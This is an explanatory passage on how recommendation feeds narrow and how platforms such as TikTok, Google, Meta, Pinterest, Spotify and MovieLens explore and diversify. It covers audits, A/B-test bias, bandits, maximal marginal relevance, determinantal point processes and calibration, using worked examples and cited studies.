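Accounts with a single interest can't show how narrow an ordinary person's feed is. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues estimated this from the first 1,000 videos in the histories of 220 real users who donated their data. They counted a video as exploiting a known interest if it was linked to the person's earlier viewing or actions, for example by sharing a hashtag or creator with one of the previous 50 videos that the person had liked or watched to the end.

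A little over half of the videos passed this test. But some matches are accidental, because many unrelated videos share hashtags. When the researchers shuffled videos among users, about 20% still matched. They subtracted this share from the total and concluded that TikTok exploits known interests in 30% to 50% of the videos.

The subtraction probably removes too much, because only videos that don't exploit an interest can be false matches. If e is the true share and a fifth of the remaining videos match by accident, an observed share of 50% gives

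e + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.5

so e is 0.375, or about 38%. That is close to the shares in the Northeastern audit's learning phase, but those figures count videos on one topic, while this one covers all of a person's interests.

Vombatkere and colleagues label every video without a match as exploration, but these videos may not all be deliberate exploration. Some may just be popular, and others may fit the person's taste in ways that hashtags don't capture.

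The share of videos that matched a known interest also varied widely between users. It was 74% in the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds and 31% in the quarter with the least. The first group liked 14% of their videos and the second liked 3%. The researchers conclude that liking and following affect personalisation most. This conclusion is partly circular, because each like gives later videos another chance to count as a match.

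In an interview with the University of Washington (2024), the researchers said that scrolling past a video faster did not seem to affect the algorithm much. Skipping cut the topic's share by about half in the cooking test, but that test measured something different. Vombatkere and colleagues found that users with the most personalised feeds skipped 11% of videos within a second, compared with 9% for those with the least personalised feeds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Quickly skipping about a tenth of all videos reveals little about which topics a user dislikes, whereas the test accounts consistently skipped one topic.

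### Repeating a TikTok audit

A later study gives some support to the estimate of 30% to 50%. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran new test accounts in January and February 2025 and found that about 36% of videos matched the accounts' interests. This is weak evidence, though, because their list of interests included hashtags as general as "fun", "love" and "cute", which would match many videos in any feed.

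The 2025 study did not reproduce another earlier finding. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran accounts on the website in 2021 and found that following a creator affected the feed most, then liking a video, then watching it for longer. In the 2025 study, watching had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed its algorithm between the studies, but Mosnar and colleagues found another possible reason. When they requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the watch histories were almost complete, but most of the accounts had no record of their likes and follows. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. The recommender may therefore never have received them. Actions in the mobile app did appear in the data, which is a good reason to prefer audits that use the app.

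Location also appeared to matter much more under one measure of similarity than under another. By a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds in different countries mostly had about a tenth as much in common as feeds within the United States. By a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, feeds in different countries were about 65% similar, compared with 80% to 90% for feeds within the United States.

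Repeating the earlier work took about nine person-months. One team's published code was missing essential parts, and the link to another team's code did not work. TikTok's website changed several times during the study, and TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the runs and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up there. Bans also limit what an audit can compare. Baumann and colleagues wanted a control group of accounts without any interests, but TikTok removed those accounts during the experiment.

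More runs would make it easier to separate real effects from chance. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments, compared with 15 in the Northeastern audit. Even a large audit describes the algorithm only as it was at the time. A joint venture took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026 and, according to Backstage's *Cracking the Code*, plans to retrain the algorithm on data from American users. That could change how fast the feed narrows and how long pressing "Not Interested" affects it.

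## Experiments with deliberate exploration at Google and Meta

Outside researchers can only infer from a feed how much a platform explores, while Google and Meta can change the amount and measure the effect. They usually do this with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a service and compares the results. But an ordinary A/B test can make exploration look harmful even when it helps.

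### Why an ordinary test misses the benefit

Exploration has an immediate downside for the people who are shown uncertain items. The benefit comes later, once the system has learned from their answers, and it reaches everyone whose recommendations come from the same model and pool of items, including the comparison group.

Suppose exploration reduces each explorer's viewing time by 1%, but the improved model adds 3% to everyone's. The explorers then watch 2% more than before and the comparison group 3% more, so the test shows a loss of one percentage point. It would show the same loss if the improvement were 10% or zero.

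Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that such a test can pick the wrong winner. If half the listeners of the earlier music service get the greedy rule and half get a rule that explores, the greedy rule may start out stuck on B while the exploring rule keeps playing A. Listeners' answers about A enter the shared record, A's score recovers, and the greedy rule switches to A without any trials of its own. Its total losses then stay below a fixed limit. The exploring rule still loses plays to its trials, so the greedy rule looks better.

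The proofs also show that when an algorithm does worse because it explores too much, it still comes out worse in the test, so sharing data misleads the company only about algorithms that explore too little. Li and colleagues suggest checking for this error while users are moved to the winning version in stages, as companies often do. If overall results get worse as more users move, the winner was probably relying on the other group's exploration.

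Google has seen this kind of leak on a live platform. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyses a test that promoted recent content in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the promotion, engagement with recent content was higher where people's past viewing was similar to that in the countries with it.

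Running a test for longer gives the benefit time to appear, but doesn't stop data leaking between the groups. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 platforms largely agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. At Netflix, for example, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. But if the groups share data throughout, the two results can agree and both be wrong. Variety may also take longer than most changes to show its full benefit. When YouTube diversified its home page, the number of people watching daily rose, and the effect was still growing after four months.

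### Testing the item or testing the person

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two purposes of exploration. Item exploration shows people new or little-watched items to find out whether the items are any good. User exploration shows a person unfamiliar content to find out whether that person likes it.

Item exploration can be spread across many people. If a hundred viewers each try the same new football video, the platform learns a lot about the video with little inconvenience to anyone. But other viewers' reactions are only weak evidence of whether a particular person likes football, so the platform has to show that person some football videos to find out.

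A platform can do a lot of one kind of exploration and little of the other. If it shows new football videos only to football fans, it tests the videos without widening the range of what anyone sees. It can also test a football fan's taste by showing them a famous cooking video, but it learns almost nothing new about the video. User exploration directly counters premature narrowing, while item exploration helps with a similar problem for videos, where a good one disappears because its first few viewers skipped it.

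### Splitting the videos as well as the users

Su and colleagues studied item exploration on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. In an ordinary test, which divides only the users, a video that becomes popular through exploration in one group also becomes popular in the other. The researchers therefore divided the videos at random too, keeping each creator's videos together, and showed each group of users only its own share.

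The share of users exploring had to match the share of videos being explored, so 5% of users explored 5% of the videos. If those users had explored the whole catalogue, they would have given each video too few views to change its prospects.

One group used the normal system. For the other, the platform reserved some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had collected a set number of positive responses, it lost access to those places and had to compete like any other. The researchers then counted how many videos later found an audience.

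| Positive responses after leaving the reserved places | Time allowed | Increase in the number of such videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

Exploration therefore found both future hits and videos with small followings. The gap in the seven-day counts widened during the test because creators in the exploring group produced more videos that found an audience.

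Having more successful videos doesn't necessarily make viewers happier, because viewing time is limited and some of these successes probably took attention from other videos. To see how the size of the catalogue affects satisfaction, the researchers ran a second test in which they hid a random share of videos from each user for four weeks. They kept the number of candidates for ranking constant. If they hid 20% of the videos, for instance, the system fetched 125 candidates instead of 100, which left 100 to rank.

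The number of satisfied daily users, as predicted by a model of survey answers, fell when videos were missing, and the loss grew over the four weeks. This loss was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that could find an audience. Su and colleagues conclude that exploration improves long-term satisfaction by letting more videos find an audience.

That conclusion combines two experiments that aren't perfectly comparable. Hiding videos at random removes established favourites along with obscure ones, so it isn't the reverse of helping new videos succeed. The researchers also expect the benefit to level off once the catalogue is large enough.

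Another of their tests gives more direct evidence that exploration helps. They trained one copy of the ranking model on data from users who received exploratory recommendations and another on data from users who didn't. They then used the copies to recommend videos to two groups without any exploration. People served by the first copy were more satisfied, and the difference grew over three months. Since neither group saw exploratory videos, the difference came from better predictions the model had learned to make, rather than from a larger catalogue.

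### The neural linear bandit

Reserving places is a blunt method, because it ignores how much the system already knows about a particular kind of video. The neural linear bandit estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Google's version predicts whether a viewer will finish a video and works in four steps:

1. A deep neural network turns information about the viewer and the video into a list of 128 numbers, φ. It learns which numbers are useful by predicting which videos people finish.
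2. A linear layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, m = φᵀβ, where β is the list of weights. The curve used in logistic regression converts the score into a chance of finishing.
3. A Bayesian calculation estimates the uncertainty of the score from the examples seen so far.
4. The system draws a random score from a normal distribution with mean m and that uncertainty as its variance. It then ranks the videos by their draws.

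The third step uses a matrix M that records which combinations of features have appeared in earlier examples:

M = εI + Σ φφᵀ

variance = σ² φᵀM⁻¹φ

The sum runs over all earlier examples, ε is a tiny number that keeps the calculation stable, I is the identity matrix, and σ² sets the overall amount of exploration. The variance is large for rare combinations of features and shrinks as examples accumulate.

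Suppose there are only two features, one marking a familiar kind of video and the other a new kind. With Google's setting of σ² = 10, the variance for each kind is almost equal to 10 divided by the number of earlier examples of that kind.

| Kind of video | Earlier examples | Score | Predicted chance of finishing | Range of about two thirds of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 | 0.8 | 69% | 67% to 71% |
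| New | 10 | 0.2 | 55% | 31% to 77% |

A greedy system would always rank the familiar kind higher. With this method, the new kind gets the higher draw about 28% of the time. If the new kind still had a score of 0.2 after 1,000 examples, it would almost never get the higher draw. This is Thompson sampling with the uncertainty attached to features rather than to individual videos, which lets the method handle a catalogue of billions.

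Google tested the method for six weeks on 0.3% of its traffic, with an equally large comparison group. Positive responses to fresh videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. This was an ordinary A/B test, so exploration doesn't always look bad in such tests.

In a separate test that also split the videos, the number of videos that passed 100 positive responses in a week rose by 5.33%. This is far less than the 119.4% increase from reserved places, probably because the bandit doesn't guarantee new videos any exposure.

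The bandit's exploration seems to focus much more on items than on people. Its uncertainty was higher for newer videos (a correlation of −0.35 with age) and less popular ones (−0.26 with popularity), but almost unrelated to how active the viewer was (0.02), although one would expect more uncertainty about someone who has given few answers. This is probably because the matrix pools everyone's data, so it measures how rare a combination of features is across the platform rather than how much the system has learned about one person. If so, the method offers limited help to someone whose taste the system has misjudged from a few early skips.

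### Finding an audience for new items

A new video can also fail because the system shows it to the wrong people. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube addresses this. The system estimates a new video's satisfaction rate from its record so far, then withholds the video from any viewer whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below that rate.

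For example, if 60 of the first 100 viewers were satisfied and all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the estimate is about 60% and the cut-off about 50%. In a live test, this rule reduced exploratory showings by 20%, yet the number of videos the main system could recommend grew by 10%.

The rule makes item exploration more efficient, but it may work against user exploration. If the system wrongly predicts that someone dislikes jazz, it will not show that person a good new jazz video.

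Pinterest decided against splitting its catalogue as Google had done. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say in *PinEqualizer* that dividing images, videos and products across search and several feeds would take too many resources. A test on a fraction of the catalogue also can't accurately measure how users respond to the whole, and the smaller selection gives users in the test a worse service. Instead, Pinterest shows one group of users only older content. It removes an equal amount of content at random for the comparison group, so that any difference comes from freshness and not from the size of the catalogue.

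At Pinterest, 41% more new items gathered enough positive responses within 28 days to leave exploration in 2025 than in 2024, though other changes at the company may have contributed. In controlled tests on one of its feeds, a version of the neural linear bandit that uses upper confidence bounds increased engagement with fresh content by 5.83% compared with a simpler method that gives a bonus to items that have been shown only a few times.

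Gudmundsson and colleagues also found that some of the apparent need for exploration came from biased predictions. Their models relied heavily on an item's past engagement, which new items lack. Hiding this information at random during training made the models rely more on the content itself. Correcting such a bias gives new items a fairer chance while showing users fewer uncertain recommendations.

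### Meta's search for new creators

Meta's Personalized Interest Exploration, deployed on the video service Facebook Watch, looks for interests that a person hasn't yet shown there. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who would enjoy basketball videos but has never seen one on the service. The system searches for creators new to that person rather than for new topics, because there are far fewer creators than videos and each creator tends to stick to one kind of content.

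The system finds candidates with an algorithm called Personalized PageRank. It starts from a creator the user watches, moves at random to someone else who watches that creator, then to another creator that person watches, and so on. It treats the creators it reaches frequently as similar to the first. The system combines the results for all the creators the user watches, then removes creators the user already knows and those with clickbait or poor engagement.

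Thompson sampling then chooses among the remaining creators separately for each user, treating a video the user engages with as a success and any other as a failure. The normal ranking would push most of these uncertain videos down, so a separate step inserts them into the feed. They made up about 6% of the videos shown.

Mahajan and colleagues split users into four groups for four weeks. Two groups saw exploratory videos and two didn't. In each pair, one group had a model trained on exploration data and the other had a model trained without it. To keep the two training sets the same size, the researchers randomly removed other data from the set that included exploration data. The table compares the other three groups with the one that had neither exploratory videos nor a model trained on exploration data.

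| What the group had | Strong connections to creators | New strong connections | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | +0.55% | +0.11% | −0.53% |
| Learning from exploration only | No clear change | No clear change | +0.28% |
| Both | +3.50% | +0.85% | No clear change |

A strong connection means that a user engaged with a creator at least a certain number of times within a certain period. Meta did not publish the number or the period.

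Exploratory videos reduced engagement when the model couldn't learn from them. When it could, engagement no longer fell, and the increase in strong connections was about six times as large. The separate effects on connections add up to far less than 3.50%, so most of the gain came from the combination. A likely explanation is that someone who enjoys one video from a new creator forms a lasting connection only if the system detects this and shows them more.

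In an ordinary A/B test, both groups would have used the shared model, so Meta would have compared the group with both exploration and learning to the group with learning only. Engagement was roughly unchanged in the first group and 0.28% higher in the second, so exploration would have appeared to reduce engagement by about 0.3%, although its true effect compared with no exploration at all was close to zero.

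More connections to new creators don't prove that people's interests became broader. A football fan's new favourite may be another football channel, and an algorithm that recommends creators with shared audiences is likely to suggest one. It will suggest basketball only if enough people who watch the fan's current creators also watch basketball.

Meta has since broadened a feed without a separate exploration step. *LIGE-GR* (2026) reports that a new method of building the video list on Instagram Reels reduced content from familiar creators by 6.23%. Content that matched known interests fell by only 1.65%, which again suggests that showing people new creators is different from showing them new interests.

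### Language models that propose new interests

Most exploration systems learn which interests go together from what people have already watched on the platform. If the platform has rarely shown jazz fans woodworking videos, it has little evidence that they might enjoy them. A large language model has learned from text outside the platform, so it can suggest connections that are missing from the viewing records.

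*LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which Google put into use on a short-video platform. The researchers divided the videos into 761 interests, each described by a list of keywords. A language model receives two of a viewer's recent interests and proposes a different one. In the paper's example, it receives buses and tropical fruit and proposes sharks and other sea life. A conventional recommender then chooses videos from the new interest for that viewer.

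Running a language model for every request would be too slow and expensive. But 761 interests make only 579,121 ordered pairs, so Google computed an answer for each pair in advance and stored the answers in a table. In live tests, the system showed a higher share of videos from interests the viewer had never engaged with than any existing recommender it was compared with. Viewers responded about as positively as they did to recommendations based on known tastes.

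Some of the proposed interests had no sensible connection to the viewer's existing ones. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's first attempt to fix this, which was to train the model directly on viewers' reactions. After 5,000 training steps, the share of answers in the required format had dropped from over 99% to 2%. The model was meant to widen people's range, but its proposals had narrowed to whatever earned the best reactions, including popular words such as "cat", "toys" and "BTS", the name of a Korean pop group.

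The researchers therefore gave the two jobs to separate language models. One proposes five times as many interests as the platform needs, and the other, trained on the reactions of many viewers, selects the most promising. Compared with the earlier version, this slightly reduced novelty but increased the share of videos that viewers watched with apparent satisfaction. People also engaged with more interests, and Google deployed the system.

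Companies define "novelty" differently, which makes such results hard to compare. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025), by Wang, Wang and colleagues, describes a model that examines the images in a video and suggests a related interest. The model had the highest novelty of the Google recommenders compared, but a recommendation counted as novel if no other recommender had made it, whether or not its topic was new to the viewer. The training examples also paired different narrow topics within the same broad category, so the model learned to suggest topics fairly close to the original ones.

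A newer Google system writes a description of each person's interests instead of looking up a pair in a table. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a language model the titles of videos a person has watched, grouped by subject. The model names the person's existing interests and suggests three related but new ones for each. For every request, the system picks one existing and one new interest at random and looks for matching videos.

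In a live test lasting over 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04%, active users by 0.03%, and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04%. If the average viewer engaged with 25 topics, the increase in topics would be one extra topic for one viewer in a hundred. The comparison group already had a highly tuned recommender, so these figures measure only what the new method added. Most of the gain in satisfying watch time came from casual users, as one would expect if exploration helps most where the system has little evidence.

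Videos from the new interests appeared 41% less often than videos from existing interests, but viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they did appear. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the later ranking stage is poor at surfacing new content. That may be right, but the ranking stage selects videos that each viewer is predicted to like. If it applies a stricter standard to unfamiliar topics, the few videos it selects should be watched more often than average, and those it rejects might be watched much less. To find out, Google would have to show viewers a random sample of the rejected videos, which would itself be exploration.

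## Ranking a list for variety as well as relevance

A service uses exploration to decide whether to try an item. It also has to decide which items to show together on a page, because a page can be poor even if every item on it is good.

Most recommenders score each item separately, and the highest-scoring items are often near-copies of each other. Suppose a viewer wants a thriller on 60% of evenings and a documentary on the other 40%, and is happy with any film of the right kind. If each film's score is its chance of suiting the viewer on a given evening, every thriller scores 60% and every documentary 40%. A list of the three highest-scoring films then contains only thrillers, and the viewer finds nothing to watch on 40% of evenings. Replacing one thriller with a documentary makes the list better, because the viewer now finds something every evening, even though the average score falls from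 60% to 53%.

Services usually deal with this in a final step called re-ranking. One model scores the candidates, and a separate rule picks the list from them. The rule usually fills the list one place at a time because there are too many possible lists to compare. With 100 candidates, there are about 17 trillion sets of ten.

### Maximal marginal relevance

An early rule that is still in use comes from work on search engines. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed filling each place with the item that has the highest value of

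λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already chosen

The relevance weight, λ, lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the rule ranks by relevance alone.

Suppose a service has three thrillers with relevance scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, a documentary with 0.70 and a comedy with 0.60. Similarity is 0.9 between films of the same genre and 0.1 between films of different genres. The top thriller takes first place. At λ = 0.7, the documentary's value for second place is 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46.

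| Candidate for second place | Relevance | Value at λ = 0.7 | Value at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second thriller | 0.88 | 0.346 | 0.702 |
| Third thriller | 0.86 | 0.332 | 0.684 |
| Documentary | 0.70 | 0.460 | 0.620 |
| Comedy | 0.60 | 0.390 | 0.530 |

With λ at 0.7, the documentary comes second and the comedy third. At 0.9, all three picks are thrillers. The second pick changes at about 0.82, so a small adjustment near that value can change the list. The varied list's average relevance is 0.73, compared with 0.88 for the three thrillers.

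Carbonell and Goldstein thought users should choose the weight themselves. They suggested starting at about 0.3 to survey a subject and moving to about 0.7 to concentrate on part of it. In their pilot with five students, four chose the new ranking over a standard one for a search task. Carbonell and Goldstein also used the rule to pick sentences for article summaries, and found no significant difference in precision between weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Both tests were very small, but the second suggests that a list can be more varied without being less relevant. When the top candidates repeat each other, a sentence further down may add something useful.

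The rule still depends on the relevance scores, so it only partly protects against premature narrowing. At λ = 0.7, the comedy needs a score of at least 0.54 to beat the second thriller. If the viewer skipped one bad comedy early on and the system now scores the whole genre at 0.2, the comedy stays off the list.

### Determinantal point processes

Maximal marginal relevance compares a candidate only with its closest match on the list. A determinantal point process instead assigns a probability to every possible set of items, and favours sets whose items are both relevant and unlike each other. For two items with relevance scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the calculation starts from a square of four numbers:

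| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Item 1** | q₁² | q₁q₂s |
| **Item 2** | q₁q₂s | q₂² |

The determinant is the product of the top-left and bottom-right numbers minus the product of the other two:

q₁²q₂² − (q₁q₂s)² = q₁²q₂²(1 − s²)

The probability of drawing a pair is proportional to this number. For the top two thrillers, it is 0.90² × 0.88² × (1 − 0.9²), or 0.119. For the top thriller and the documentary, it is 0.90² × 0.70² × (1 − 0.1²), or 0.393. The mixed pair is therefore 3.3 times as likely. Two identical films have a similarity of 1 and a determinant of zero, so they never appear together.

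*Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) explains this geometrically, representing each item as an arrow. The arrow's length is the item's relevance, and arrows for similar items point in similar directions. The determinant is the square of the area that two arrows span, or of the volume that three arrows span. Two long arrows that point almost the same way span little area, so two relevant but very similar items have a small determinant.

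The volume also reflects repetition that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose a thriller and a nature documentary have nothing in common, and a true-crime documentary lies exactly halfway between them. Its similarity to each is 0.71, so maximal marginal relevance would apply only a moderate penalty. But its arrow lies in the same plane as the other two, so the three span no volume and the process never puts them all on one list. This may not suit a viewer who loves true crime because it combines the other two.

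YouTube has used this method. In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) report that it substantially increased both short-term and long-term engagement.

### Calibration

Neither of these methods is designed to produce a particular mix. If a viewer's history is 70% thrillers and 30% documentaries, a list that is half documentaries is more varied than one that is 30% documentaries, but it fits the viewer less well. Calibration means matching the proportions in the list to those in the person's history, so this viewer should get about seven thrillers and three documentaries in a list of ten.

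Suppose 70% of what a person watches is thrillers and 30% is documentaries. A system trained for accuracy can easily show this person ten thrillers, and *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) demonstrates this with a similar example. A system that knows only the genres is right 70% of the time if it always predicts a thriller, but only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if it predicts thrillers 70% of the time and documentaries 30% of the time.

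Information about individual films may not change this. Steck estimated from MovieLens data that people are about 2.1 times as likely to play the top film in a genre as the tenth. The viewer in the example is 2.33 times (70/30) as likely to choose a thriller as a documentary. The tenth thriller is therefore more likely to be played than the top documentary, and the most accurate list has no documentaries.

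Steck, who worked at Netflix, re-ranks the candidates to get the highest value of

(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × C

Here a higher λ means less weight on relevance, the reverse of its role in maximal marginal relevance. C measures the mismatch between the history and the list:

C = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is a genre's share of the history and q is its share of the list. Steck mixes 1% of the history into q, because a missing genre would otherwise make C infinite. For the viewer in the example, C takes these values:

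| Thrillers and documentaries in the list | C |
|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.13 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.15 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.03 |
| 7 and 3 | 0 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.02 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.08 |

Adding the first documentary removes most of the mismatch. The measure is therefore good at protecting minor interests, which a system trained for accuracy is most likely to drop.

But calibration can't find an interest the person has never had a chance to show. If the service never offered this viewer a comedy, comedy makes up none of the history, so its target share is zero. Replacing one of the seven thrillers with a comedy raises C from 0 to 0.11, so the formula counts the comedy as an error. Calibration also copies any mistakes in the history. More than 30% of the Spotify engineer's streams were sleep music, so about 30% of a calibrated playlist would have been too. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and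 Jannach, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, points out that calibration can even make the list less varied for someone with a single-theme history.

Steck acknowledges that a calibrated list may keep people in their filter bubble, and suggests mixing other genres into the target:

new target = β × general mix + (1 − β) × personal history

If β is 0.1 and the general mix gives ten genres equal shares, the viewer's target becomes 64% thrillers, 28% documentaries and 1% for each of the other eight genres. In a list of 50 films, that reserves about four places for untried genres. This modest form of exploration helps only if the system learns from the viewer's answers. Steck's experiments did not include this exploration.

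### How much relevance a varied list loses

To measure how much calibration reduces accuracy, Steck hid 1% of the films people had liked in the MovieLens ratings and calculated recall, the share of those hidden films that appeared in the lists.

| λ | Recall, 10 films | C, 10 films | Recall, 50 films | C, 50 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no calibration) | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
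| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

In a list of ten, the first 60% of the improvement in C lowers recall by about 5%, but pushing calibration to the limit lowers it by more than half. A list of 50 has room for both relevance and calibration, so at λ = 0.95 its mismatch falls by 80% and its recall by only 2%.

Tests on old data can overstate or understate how much adding variety worsens a list. A documentary the viewer would have loved but never came across counts as a miss, which exaggerates the harm. The tests understate it if people react worse to a varied page than the scores predict.

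The French government's pass Culture app gives young people credit to spend on culture, and they spend much of it on books and cinema. To interest them in theatre, dance and museums, the app's team tried a determinantal point process that picked 60 varied suggestions from 1,000 candidates. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day live test with about 400,000 users. One version of the process considered predicted relevance as well as variety, and the other considered only variety.

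| Version | Click rate | Novelty score (maximum 6.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recommendations | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| Variety and relevance | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| Variety only | 0.29% | 3.59 |

The novelty score gives points for suggestions outside the user's past categories, venues and genres. It rose by 12% and 15%, while clicks fell by 37% and 46%. In the offline test, the novelty score had risen by 23% and 26%, while predicted relevance had fallen by only 24% and 27%. Most users in the offline sample were active, which may partly explain the difference.

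The ministry might accept fewer clicks if more of them led to something new, but judging by the table, this probably didn't happen. If the clicked suggestions were as novel as the average suggestion, the total novelty of what people clicked on fell by about 29% in the better version. The test also measured variety only in the suggestions, not in the bookings. Ibrahim and colleagues plan to give relevance more weight, which seems right because ignoring it altogether reduced clicks by another 14% and raised the novelty score by only 2%.

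Of the 53 papers on calibration in Corrêa da Silva and Jannach's survey, 88% report only offline tests and only one reports a test on a live service. That paper, *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023), describes a test at the broadcaster TV 2 that matched the mix of popular and obscure titles to each person's habits. The service promoted less popular titles without lowering the click rate. But Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that the effect depends on how the designers separate popular titles from obscure ones, and that a cautious setting may change too little to affect behaviour.

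Calibration can even raise engagement if the old target mix was wrong. Spotify's home page combines music and podcasts, and its earlier method copied each listener's mix over the past 90 days. That average can hide a habit of playing podcasts in the morning and music at night. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement that chooses the mix based on the time, the device and the listener's past behaviour. It learns from yes-or-no feedback on whether the listener played anything from the page.

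In a live test, people played 36.6% more of the podcasts they were shown, as a rate, and the rate for all content rose by 3.93%. Total listening time rose by 1.28%. The comparison group already had calibrated pages, so the test doesn't measure how much engagement is lost by calibrating rather than not calibrating. It shows that a person's average history can be a poor guide to what they want now. The new method also explores, but only 1.5% of the time and mostly near the listener's usual mix, because mixes chosen at random produced too many rejections. A listener with no podcast history is therefore unlikely to get a page full of podcasts.

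*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* reports that another way to add variety, swapping in random items, didn't help in simulations. The researchers divided the number of categories shown to simulated users who sought variety by the number shown to passive ones. Replacing up to 30% of a list at random lowered this ratio slightly. But the ratio is a questionable guide because it can fall even when both groups see more categories. If random items raise the two counts from 10 and 6 to 13 and 9, for example, the ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.44. A completely random recommender scored 1.35, even though it ignores what users do, perhaps because the variety-seeking users looked at more pages.

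### YouTube's test of diversifying by intent

The right amount of variety can change from one visit to the next. Someone may open YouTube in the morning to catch up with a favourite channel and in the evening to look for something new. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates whether a person wants to watch familiar creators or ones they haven't watched before, and arranges the page accordingly.

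The system fills the page from the top, and for each new place it assumes that the viewer rejected everything above. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the viewer wants a familiar creator, and that a viewer in that mood enjoys half of such videos. If the first video is from a familiar creator and the viewer turns it down, Bayes' rule gives a new chance of

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3) = 54%

After a second rejected video from a familiar creator, the chance falls to 37%, and exploration becomes the more likely intent. This gives videos from new creators a better chance further down the page, and the system doesn't have to measure how similar any two videos are.

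The system raises each video's estimated chance of satisfying the viewer to the power γ, then multiplies the video's usual score by the result. A higher γ gives these estimates more influence on the ranking. With γ at 0.02, as in YouTube's live test, doubling the estimated chance of an intent raises the scores of matching videos by only about 1.4%, so the method mostly changes the order of videos with nearly equal scores.

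Even so, YouTube's measure of user enjoyment rose by 0.09% and the number of daily users by 0.05%. People also watched videos on more topics, and this effect grew during the test. These gains are small, but the comparison group's pages already used methods for variety and novelty, including one similar to YouTube's earlier determinantal method.

Under the system, people with little predicted interest in exploring saw fewer new creators than the comparison group did. At about the 80th percentile of predicted interest, people saw roughly the same number but watched 4% more of those creators' videos. So at least part of the benefit came from better timing and selection rather than from showing more new creators.

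Wang and colleagues also varied γ from 0.005 to 0.04. As γ rose, people watched a wider range of topics and more new creators, while the predicted relevance of the page fell steadily. The number of daily users peaked at a γ of about 0.02. This is the clearest evidence that giving up some relevance can be worthwhile, but that a service can give up too much. The best setting for daily use isn't necessarily the best for each viewer. Wang and colleagues also counted a familiar topic from a new creator as exploration.

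### A broad carousel and a slider on MovieLens

In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) tested whether MovieLens users would welcome a wider selection if the site offered it openly. They first interviewed 17 active users. Of the 16 who answered a question about pigeonholing, 12 had felt that the site's recommendations were too narrow. But six of the ten who gave a clear opinion on narrow recommendations were neutral, saying that either narrow or broad ones could be useful.

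The researchers then ran a six-week experiment with 1,859 active users. They sorted the site's films into 24 clusters. One group got an extra row of "Broad Recommendations" that drew on all 24. Another got a similar row with a five-level slider that set its range, from about five related clusters to all 24. A control group kept the old page. The researchers also split users in half by how varied their past ratings were.

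| Average logins per month | Old page | Broad row | Row and slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower tastes, during the test | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Narrower tastes, three months after | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Broader tastes, during the test | 10.6 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
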